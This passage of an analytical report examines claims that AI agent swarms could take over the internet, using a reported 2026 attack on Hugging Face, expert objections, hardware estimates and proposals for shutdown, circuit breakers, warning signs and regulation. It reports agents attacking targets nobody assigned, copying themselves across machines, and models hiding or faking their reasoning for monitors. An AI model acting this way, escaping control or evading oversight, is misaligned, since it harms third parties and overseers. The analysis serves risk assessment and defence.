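The outage of the NSA's classified internal network has the clearest connection with AI. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to repair them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this work. But Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reported that it was still unknown whether a person or an AI had found the flaw involved. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to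 DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*.

*Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) describes a hearing where politicians disagreed about whether the incidents were connected. Clayton called them "unrelated", while Representative James Walkinshaw said they were "not coincidences" because everyone was "frantically patching systems". Both could be partly right, because pressure to patch quickly can make failures more common everywhere without any one failure causing the next. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks gave the same explanation as Walkinshaw, but the public accounts from Apple and the aviation authority don't establish that rushed patching caused their outages.

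No AI is known to have taken control in these incidents. They are better evidence of the pressure to replace insecure software, because they show that repairing old systems in a hurry can also disable them.

### How an AI would differ from a worm

Past worms could not devise new attacks. Conficker gained new ways of spreading, such as infected USB devices, only when its creators wrote an update. An AI might not need an update, as the prototype worm showed in the laboratory.

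An AI might also correct mistakes that helped to stop earlier worms. The Morris worm copied itself so often that it clogged the computers it infected, which made it easy to notice. GAO found that with a few changes it could have caused widespread damage. WannaCry contained an off switch that a researcher, Marcus Hutchins, triggered by registering a web address. The historical record may therefore understate what a more careful attacker could do, although the table also leaves out the many worms that never spread far.

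The clearest advantage of the old worms is their small size. Slammer, which infected most of about 75,000 vulnerable machines within ten minutes in 2003, was 376 bytes long. The largest Qwen model in Palisade's experiment took up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times as much, and needed hardware that most computers lack. The cameras that Mirai infected could not have run it. An AI could instead direct small programs from a few places, but defenders could try to cut its connection to them, as they did with Conficker.

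Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws, but they may not benefit as quickly as attackers. According to Thapa and colleagues, an attacker can try whatever works, while the operator of a power grid needs approval, testing and very few false alarms. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, thinks AI is still not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Attackers also use AI to work out from a published repair which flaw it fixes. Waiting several months to install a repair, as happened with Conficker, would therefore be much more dangerous, but the NSA's experience shows that rushing is also risky.

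The objection about size applies mainly to the intrusion route. On the invited route, firms and their vendors provide the hardware, so the CrowdStrike outage is a better comparison than the Slammer worm. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1 percent of the affected machines first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company later promised to release such updates in stages. Staged releases work well against an update that fails at once, but less well against one that seems to work, such as the altered software that SolarWinds' customers ran for months without noticing.

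## Expert forecasts and the dispute over feasibility

The largest worms and botnets of the past reached around ten million machines. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He thought the damage could amount to hundreds of billions of dollars. Security specialists objected within days. Most accepted that agents are getting better at hacking, but many doubted that a takeover on this scale was feasible.

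### What Amodei argued

Amodei's reasoning is short:

1. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and some agents sacrificed their own results for the group.
2. A swarm with similar misalignment but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage.
3. AI has been improving much faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.
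4. Therefore a swarm could be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

The essay appeared on 12 September, so his forecast covers March to September 2027. He called it a worry and gave no probability. The forecast is about ability, and agents could become capable of a takeover without ever attempting one.

He offered no model of how it would happen. The essay's opening argument contains no estimate of how many computers the agents would control, how they would keep control of them or how capable they would need to be. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, also remarked on the lack of specifics.

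Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells AI models, and it sold shares to the public two months after the essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that when AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. But he was also asking for limits on his own business. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Amodei's rival Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down, but Altman doesn't mention a botnet in the reply Franzen quotes.

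The assumption that misalignment will stay the same has received too little attention. Evidence from the latest models is mixed. GPT-6 Astra kept to the limits in OpenAI's tests better than its predecessor, but was more likely to attack outside targets when its instructions didn't mention the internet. Constant misalignment is therefore a reasonable pessimistic assumption, but misalignment could increase or decrease.

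The forecast also assumes that a more capable swarm would escape. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who called the sandboxes' security "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blamed negligence. If they are right, better precautions could stop a somewhat stronger swarm.

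### Whether the internet is too varied

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it runs on many different networks and technologies. Dhamani said it is more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

Past worms support this objection, since even Conficker infected only a small share of unpatched computers. Variety among computers is probably a weaker barrier to an AI that can adapt its attack to each machine, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, though slowly.

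The answer to Dhamani's question changes how plausible the forecast is.

| Possible meaning of "take over the internet" | Nearest precedent | Would variety prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling most connected computers | None: Conficker's 15 million would be about 1.5 percent of the number of computers that run Windows | Very probably |
| Controlling millions of computers that their owners can't clear | Conficker, which lasted for years | No |
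| Disrupting services that most people depend on | CrowdStrike's faulty update, which crashed 8.5 million machines | No |

Amodei's phrase "the entire internet" suggests the most extreme version of the scenario, but "persistent botnet" and his damage estimate better fit a botnet of millions of computers. Dhamani's objection is very strong against the extreme version but weak against the others.

Rahul Madduluri, the technology chief of the security company Doppel, said that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The CrowdStrike and SolarWinds incidents show that one supplier can be enough. A popular application can also give an attacker wide reach. Researchers at the company Calif used AI to help build a worm that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to their owners' contacts without anyone clicking anything, according to a New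 York Times report that Sabin cites.

Agents have already interfered with the software supply chain. Franzen, citing Reuters, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a service from which programmers download Ruby code, and that researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages. Publishing a malicious package is less serious than breaking into a supplier like SolarWinds, since a new package doesn't harm firms that don't install it. But RubyGems is the kind of target that Madduluri had in mind.

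Madduluri's reply supports a smaller claim than Amodei's. He said that swarms could cause "many billions in damage today", which past worms did without AI. Damage of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean, would be about 14 times what WannaCry and NotPetya cost together. A compromised supplier also gives defenders one obvious place to start, so the reply is a better explanation of how agents could quickly do great harm than of how they could keep control.

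### What a swarm costs to run

A traditional botnet costs its owner very little to maintain because the hijacked devices do the work. Rob T. Lee, of the security training company SANS Institute, pointed out to Sabin that a swarm of agents also needs a model and the computing power to run it, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can watch the swarm's activity and cut it off, and if the swarm uses an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the computing.

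The cost depends heavily on how varied the targets are. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost about $260 per successful exploit. If each of ten million computers needed a separate exploit at that price, the total would be $2.6 billion. If they all had the same flaw, the cost per machine of developing the exploit would be negligible. Lee's and Dhamani's objections therefore support each other, but both are much weaker if the flaw is in software that everybody uses.

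Lee's point about control holds as long as the provider is paying attention. OpenAI could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face at any time, but it took nine days to realise that they were its own. Some criminals have also moved to open-weight models after running into Claude's safeguards, according to Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. A provider can't cut them off from those models, though they still have to pay to run them.

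Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, is less reassured. He told Ortutay that once an AI runs on hardware outside its developer's control, "there's no one to turn you off". The hardware's owner could still cut the power, but Aguirre answers that the owner may not know the AI is there. So the two of them disagree mainly about how likely someone would be to notice. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both, since Hugging Face noticed the agents well before OpenAI did.

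### How much hardware a model needs

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the idea of an AI reappearing on computers around the world "completely unrealistic", because the smartest current models "require massive data centers just to run them". A rough calculation can test this:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and developers usually store each one in one or two bytes. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes. The table compares two sizes of model with the memory of an office computer (16 GB) and of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip (80 GB).

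| Model | Memory for the weights | Compared with the office computer | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 GB | More than 3 times its memory | 1 |
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,000 GB | More than 60 times its memory | 13 |

These are minimum figures, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. The clerk's computer couldn't hold either model. Thickstun is right that a model of the larger size needs equipment that hardly any home or office has.

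He also said that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host such systems. That is true as a share of all computers, but the absolute amount is large. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. At 13 chips per copy, that would be enough for over a million copies of a trillion-parameter model, though this shows only the rough scale because the estimate measures computing power, not memory. Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the total has grown by more than 300 percent a year since 2022.

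Most of these chips are in data centres, whose owners have paid a great deal for them and have good reason to know what runs on them. A million copies running unnoticed is therefore far less plausible than it would seem from the total. The hardware limit makes it much harder for a very large model to run in many places, but an AI may be able to control computers that it cannot run on.

Thickstun said he would find these fears more realistic if there were evidence that such models could replicate on other systems. Palisade's demonstration provided that evidence for small models, when the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself across three undefended machines. His objection is therefore weaker for models of about Qwen's size than for the largest ones. The remaining dispute is whether a model that fits on one or two chips will become capable enough to keep control of machines that people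 are defending. Nobody has tested this on a realistic network.

### The missing steps

Greg Notch, the technology chief of the security company Expel, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He complained to Sabin that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how those plots would become reality.

This is the most damaging of the replies because it identifies a gap in Amodei's argument, which goes directly from a more capable swarm to a lasting takeover. The Hugging Face agents depended on OpenAI's servers and reached only a few dozen outside machines. To form a persistent botnet, agents would also have to take control of computers with many different owners and keep it after their developer found out. Greater hacking skill makes taking control more likely, but it doesn't obviously let agents keep it, since that also depends on where the model runs.

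An unexplained forecast can still be correct, and Amodei may have had a good reason to leave out the steps, since a workable plan for taking over the internet would be dangerous to publish. Without them, readers have to rely on his judgement, which is much weaker evidence than an argument they can check.

Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, argued that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous" because thousands of agents making adequate decisions could cause serious disruption. If each attempt to break in had an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The laboratory worm spread even though most of its attempts failed.

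The same arithmetic helps defenders, because if each attempt had a 1 percent chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly set one off. Agents that make many mistakes can therefore do a lot of damage, but they will struggle to stay hidden. Nelson's reply is convincing for disruption but much less convincing for the persistent control that Amodei described.

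Nearly all of these specialists work for companies that sell security products or training. Such companies tend to profit from alarm, so the doubts of Dhamani and Notch carry a little extra weight.

### What the trend in AI ability supports

Amodei's claim that AI is improving quickly has better evidence than the rest of his forecast. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizons of public models on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

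If that pace continued, time horizons would be about 3 times as long after 6 months and 10 times as long after 12:

growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

Twenty-seven hours would become roughly 86 hours and then 272 hours, or about two and then seven working weeks. But nobody knows how many weeks of skilled work a takeover of the internet would require, or whether it resembles a single long task, so we can't use the trend to predict when a takeover would happen.

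Some evidence also suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

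Time horizons themselves are uncertain. As of January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time matters more for a forecast, because at the doubling time METR currently estimates, a horizon error of that size would shift the date at which models reach a given level by only about four months.

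The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that multiplying a model's time horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters less for current models, whose horizons are already far beyond 30 minutes.

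A more serious doubt is whether these tasks represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap amounts to about 18 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months, and more if, as Naam argues, abilities on real work grow more slowly. This delay alone would move the forecast well past September 2027 if a takeover resembles messy real work more than a benchmark.

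Breaking into computers probably resembles the tasks on which AI progress has recently accelerated, because an agent can easily tell whether it has succeeded. Epoch AI found that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Staying hidden for months and anticipating what defenders will do take judgement, and feedback comes slowly. Designing evaluations also takes judgement, and METR's employees found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), though newer models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. The trend therefore supports the claims that an AI could gain access and reach many machines better than the claim that people couldn't remove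 it.

Forecasts based on this trend have not been wildly wrong. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. In March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (95 percent interval 5.3 to 66), she decided that her forecast was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By November the best public models had reached 27 hours, close to her January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

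### What employees of AI companies think

Axios notes that the big AI laboratories work with new models weeks before releasing them and have early data on future ones, so their warnings may concern progress that is still secret.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen unnamed sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors.

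If that is accurate, it further weakens METR's reassurance from the spring, which relied on being able to read the models' reasoning. But the article draws on only two dozen sources, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so it can't show what share of the staff is worried. The article describes fears about losing control in general, and none of the employees it quotes predicts a botnet.

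OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, since an unreleased model carried out most of it.

More than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a milder letter in July, according to Fortune. They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter shows that concern extends well beyond Amodei, but a person could sign it without believing that agents will take over the internet in any particular year.

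Some outsiders are more alarmed than the companies. Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in June, argued that Anthropic had understated the danger and that self-improving AI could copy itself to networks around the world. He expected the cycle of improvement to shrink from months to seconds. That seems far too fast, because even an AI that designs its own successor has to train and test it on physical chips.

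### Reports and surveys

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to a consensus view. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which was led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February. It concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The Hugging Face incident five months later doesn't meet the *Report*'s definition of loss of control, so it doesn't contradict these findings.

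Surveys have mostly asked about much worse outcomes. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked one group for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 10 percent. It asked another group about the same outcome from AI advances in general, and the median was only 5 percent, even though this broader question includes every case covered by the narrower one. The answers evidently depend a good deal on wording. They also predate capable agents, and they do not measure how likely an AI is to control many computers without destroying humanity.

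No survey or public forecasting question appears to match Amodei's forecast. A useful question would need a date, a scale and a test of whether the AI keeps control. One such question is whether, by 12 September 2027, AI agents that nobody told to spread will control at least a million computers, belonging to at least a thousand organisations, and still control them 30 days after the agents are discovered. The Hugging Face attack would fall far short of this, and the CrowdStrike outage wouldn't count because nobody gained control of the machines. Forecasters who disagree about whether an AI could "take over the internet" might give similar answers to such a question.

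## Whether people could regain control of the machines

Whether AI agents could hold a million computers for a month after being discovered depends partly on the people trying to remove them. However clever the AI is, someone can remove it from the clerk's office computer simply by unplugging the machine, erasing the disk and reinstalling the software.

### Why many machines are harder than one

People cleaning a large network have to find every copy of the AI. Suppose it has spread to 10,000 computers, and a search has a 99.9 percent chance of detecting it on each one. The search will miss ten computers on average, and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding them all. If those ten can reinfect the rest, the work starts again. The owner can prevent this by repairing the flaw that let the AI in, or by erasing every computer whether or not it looks infected, as Maersk did in ten days after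 the NotPetya attack.

A firm can give that order only for its own machines. If an AI were running on computers in thirty countries, thousands of owners would be hosting it without knowing, and no government could make all of them act. Gruetzemacher concludes that no nation could manage such an incident without either getting other nations' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline would help governments warn each other, but they would still have to find the machines running the AI.

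When an AI has broken into a firm's computers, the main problem is finding it. Nobody at the firm wants it there, so nobody will object to removing it once the IT department finds it. A firm that has adopted an AI knows where it is, and its main problem is doing without it. For example, a firm knows about its invoicing agent because it pays for it, and the provider can usually stop the agent within minutes, but then nobody pays the invoices.

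A manager who suspects the agent has to compare two costs. Switching it off makes financial sense if

p × H > c × d

where p is the chance that the agent will do serious harm, H is the cost of that harm, c is the daily cost of being without the agent, and d is the number of days until something else can do the work. If each day costs $40,000 and a replacement takes ten days, switching off costs $400,000. A 10 percent chance of $2 million in damage is worth only $200,000, so the manager leaves the agent running. Thousands of firms could make the same choice about the same AI, even though each has a working off switch. None of them would be counting the damage to the others.

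### Last resorts with worldwide reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, covers three extreme responses to an AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer assumed that the AI was an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He chose options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone, and left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

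The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground, ideally including the hardware that runs the AI. But each pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

Buildings also weaken the pulse, and windowless metal siding reduces its strength tenfold. Large computing centres might therefore survive while the power grid failed, which could do more harm to people than to the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

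Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The government could disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, but it would need control of many companies outside the United States.
- **Names.** It could disable the servers behind the system that turns web addresses into numbers. This looks more practical, since organisations based in the United States run most of them. But stored records would keep many addresses working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly.
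- **Physical connections.** It could disconnect exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 cables, and private and satellite links would remain.

Any of these would disrupt payments, public safety and industrial control systems. Vermeer thinks that the first two might be feasible for a time but that a full physical shutdown is not. Even a successful shutdown would leave the AI on every machine it had reached, and people would have to coordinate its removal and send out repairs without the internet.

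Vermeer's last option is to release other AI tools against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" would look for the AI and delete it. These tools would do less direct damage than a pulse or a shutdown, but people might lose control of them too. Limits strict enough to keep a hunter under control might also make it too weak to win. However, its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. Vermeer judges these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

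He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan a coordinated response before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore more important. Recovery may still be possible, because he assumed an exceptionally dangerous AI and excluded most ordinary remedies. His options are also of little use when people have invited the AI in, because a firm that is afraid to lose its invoicing agent gains nothing from a response that also shuts down its bank.

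### Circuit breakers and escalation

Most incidents would need a much milder response. Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, bases the response on how severe the incident is and whether the AI is working against people.

For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. These would automatically disconnect systems that are affecting each other too quickly, and let people restart the systems soon afterwards. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Against a hostile AI, he recommends increasingly severe steps that people authorise one at a time. People would keep each step in place until they had verified that it was safe to relax it, because a hostile AI could exploit an early restart.

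| Severity | Accident | Hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no major limits on infrastructure | Automatic off switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| Class 1: major limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
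| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries at once | Shutdown of power and production |

A response should be used only when the AI would otherwise do about as much damage as the response itself. By this rule, a government shouldn't shut down a national network to stop an AI that is stealing a few million dollars. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve them for an imminent threat to human control as a whole.

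Two of his cases closely match the two routes. One is a swarm of fairly simple agents that copy themselves across cloud services and household devices. The other is "slow capture", in which people gradually lose control as they come to depend on AI and forget how to do the work. He classes slow capture as an accident, but a circuit breaker seems poorly suited to it. There may be no sudden event to trigger the breaker, and a firm that restarts its systems will be as dependent on AI as before.

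After containing a hostile AI, responders would still have to remove it before lifting the restrictions, because it might have left dormant copies that start again when people reconnect the machines. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in July, when agents running on a second model used what earlier agents had left behind.

Gruetzemacher says the framework needs significant work before anyone could use it. It doesn't cover how to detect an incident or confirm what is happening, yet responders need to know whether an AI is hostile to choose between the two approaches. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until a week after it had cut them off. Circuit breakers have an advantage here because they can act before anyone knows the AI's motives.

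### Warning signs

People have more options if they notice the danger early. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Their report, for the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes seven signs to watch for:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing aligned
- manipulation of users or operators
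- deception
- actions to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as wider permissions
- competent pursuit of a goal that fitted its training but is wrong in a new situation
- gradual loss of alignment after release

Warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any of the signs, to 5, when corrective measures no longer work. At Level 1 the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in ordinary use, several signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

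The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in an evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but it did measurable harm to another company, which suggests Level 4. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also found no clear consensus among specialists on the best warning signs or on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control.

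The signs are useful only if people can see them and act on them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). In June, OpenAI's responders failed to act on what they saw. A list of signs would therefore be more useful if it also stated who must stop the AI when a sign appears.

### What people have practised

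Officials have practised making decisions in such a crisis. Robot Insurgency, the exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, simulated a global cyberattack by rogue agents. According to RAND, the AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. The Institute for Security and Technology has also run two exercises, which revealed a gap in understanding of the possible consequences of losing control. Neither exercise tested the institute's seven signs, which it had not yet published.

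Such exercises can show whether officials understand a problem and know whom to call, but not whether they could remove an AI from a real network. The best evidence on removal comes from July, when Hugging Face and OpenAI locked agents out and rebuilt servers. Both companies worked mainly on their own machines, and neither had to shut down anyone else's.

Circuit breakers have long been used in stock markets, nuclear plants and power grids. National and international circuit breakers for AI are still proposals, as are the steps for escalating against a hostile AI and all three of Vermeer's options. Vermeer points out that nobody could be sure what an electromagnetic pulse would do to modern electronics without setting one off.

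### Limiting access and keeping replacements

Owners can do much more before they install an AI than after they lose control of it. Stix and colleagues advise them to consider first whether a failure in that setting would be especially serious and whether it could spread to connected systems. For each tool, owners should then ask whether the job requires it and what harm it would make possible. The clerk's agent needs to read invoices and prepare payments, but not to install software. Stix and colleagues also warn that future AI might persuade poorly informed users to give it more access. A firm could guard against this by requiring a second person to approve any new permission.

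Requiring a person to approve updates limits how many machines an AI can change at once. This works only if the approval happens on a system the AI doesn't control and the reviewer has time to read the changes. Since AI can write code much faster than people can review it, a firm might reserve its most careful reviews for changes to permissions, security software and the update service.

Switching off an AI is cheaper when a working replacement is available. In the earlier example, if the firm had kept its old invoicing program ready to take over within a day, switching off the agent would cost $40,000 instead of $400,000. The same 10 percent suspicion would then be enough to justify switching it off. The firm could test the replacement by working without the agent for one day each quarter, which would quickly reveal an expired licence or a missing password. If only an AI can maintain the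 firm's programs, the firm also needs a programmer who can learn to maintain them.

Gruetzemacher similarly argues that a country's leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if supplies of food, medicine and power can survive it. He thinks protecting these supplies is politically easier than slowing AI development, but says no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

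Narrow permissions mainly protect against an AI that people have invited onto their machines. They also help somewhat against an intruder, which gains less by taking over an agent that can do very little. Replacements are useful in both cases, provided the AI can't reach them. Stix and colleagues also want emergency plans, because they think a threat of losing control will very probably arise at some point.

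### What new rules would have changed in July 2026

Since the Hugging Face attack, governments and companies have proposed or adopted several rules for developers. The attack is useful for testing these rules because much is known about its timing.

| Measure | Status | Likely effect in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | None, because the state said the attack didn't qualify |
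| New York's RAISE Act: report within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A faster report, if the attack qualified |
| Illinois's SB 315: independent audits every year | Audits begin in 2028 | Auditors might have questioned tests without full monitoring |
| Paris Call: share alerts about serious incidents | Signed in November 2026, with no deadlines | An alert to others, once OpenAI understood what had happened |
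| Evaluators working inside AI companies | Anthropic began in October 2026 | Somebody from outside might have challenged the decision to continue |
| Amodei's proposed law | An outline | Depends on whether it covers unreleased models |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the reporting rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois audits. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the attack fell short of this threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks California should have adopted his broader original bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California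 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

A lower threshold wouldn't necessarily have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Counted from 20 July, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen later, on 23 July, and the 15-day deadline on 4 August. Counted from the first correct diagnosis, on 27 June, the deadlines would have been 30 June and 12 July, and only the first would have come before the attack. But in late June nobody knew of any harm outside OpenAI, so it is doubtful that either law would have required a report.

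Reports may do more to prevent later incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, and says California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state can also act after an incident. In November its attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

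An annual audit could easily have missed the agents' misuse of the package server, which lasted only about two months. It would have been more likely to reveal an ongoing practice, such as running hacking tests without the best monitors. The Paris Call is weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, signed it, but it promises outside testing only "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

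Evaluators inside OpenAI might have made the most difference, because they could have acted during the two weeks between the diagnosis and the attack. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outsiders the kind of access employees have, so they could check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team, from METR, which will publish its risk assessments.

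SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small for the job, that it has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The lack of independent authority is the most serious problem for a case like July's. An evaluator could have told OpenAI to stop the run, but OpenAI could have ignored the advice. METR's work at Anthropic does have one protection against quiet censorship. METR may disclose that the company has removed something and whether METR's findings depend on the missing material.

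Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race it wants to slow. This objection is stronger against voluntary pledges than against a law, and Anthropic had already proposed a law in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the law would give a government agency the power to block risky models and would set up a system for assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that it would also require testing for loss of control.

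Amodei's November outline adds speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He also calls for risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies. He writes that Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for "commercially released models". A law that covered only released models would have missed most of the agents in July, which ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model.
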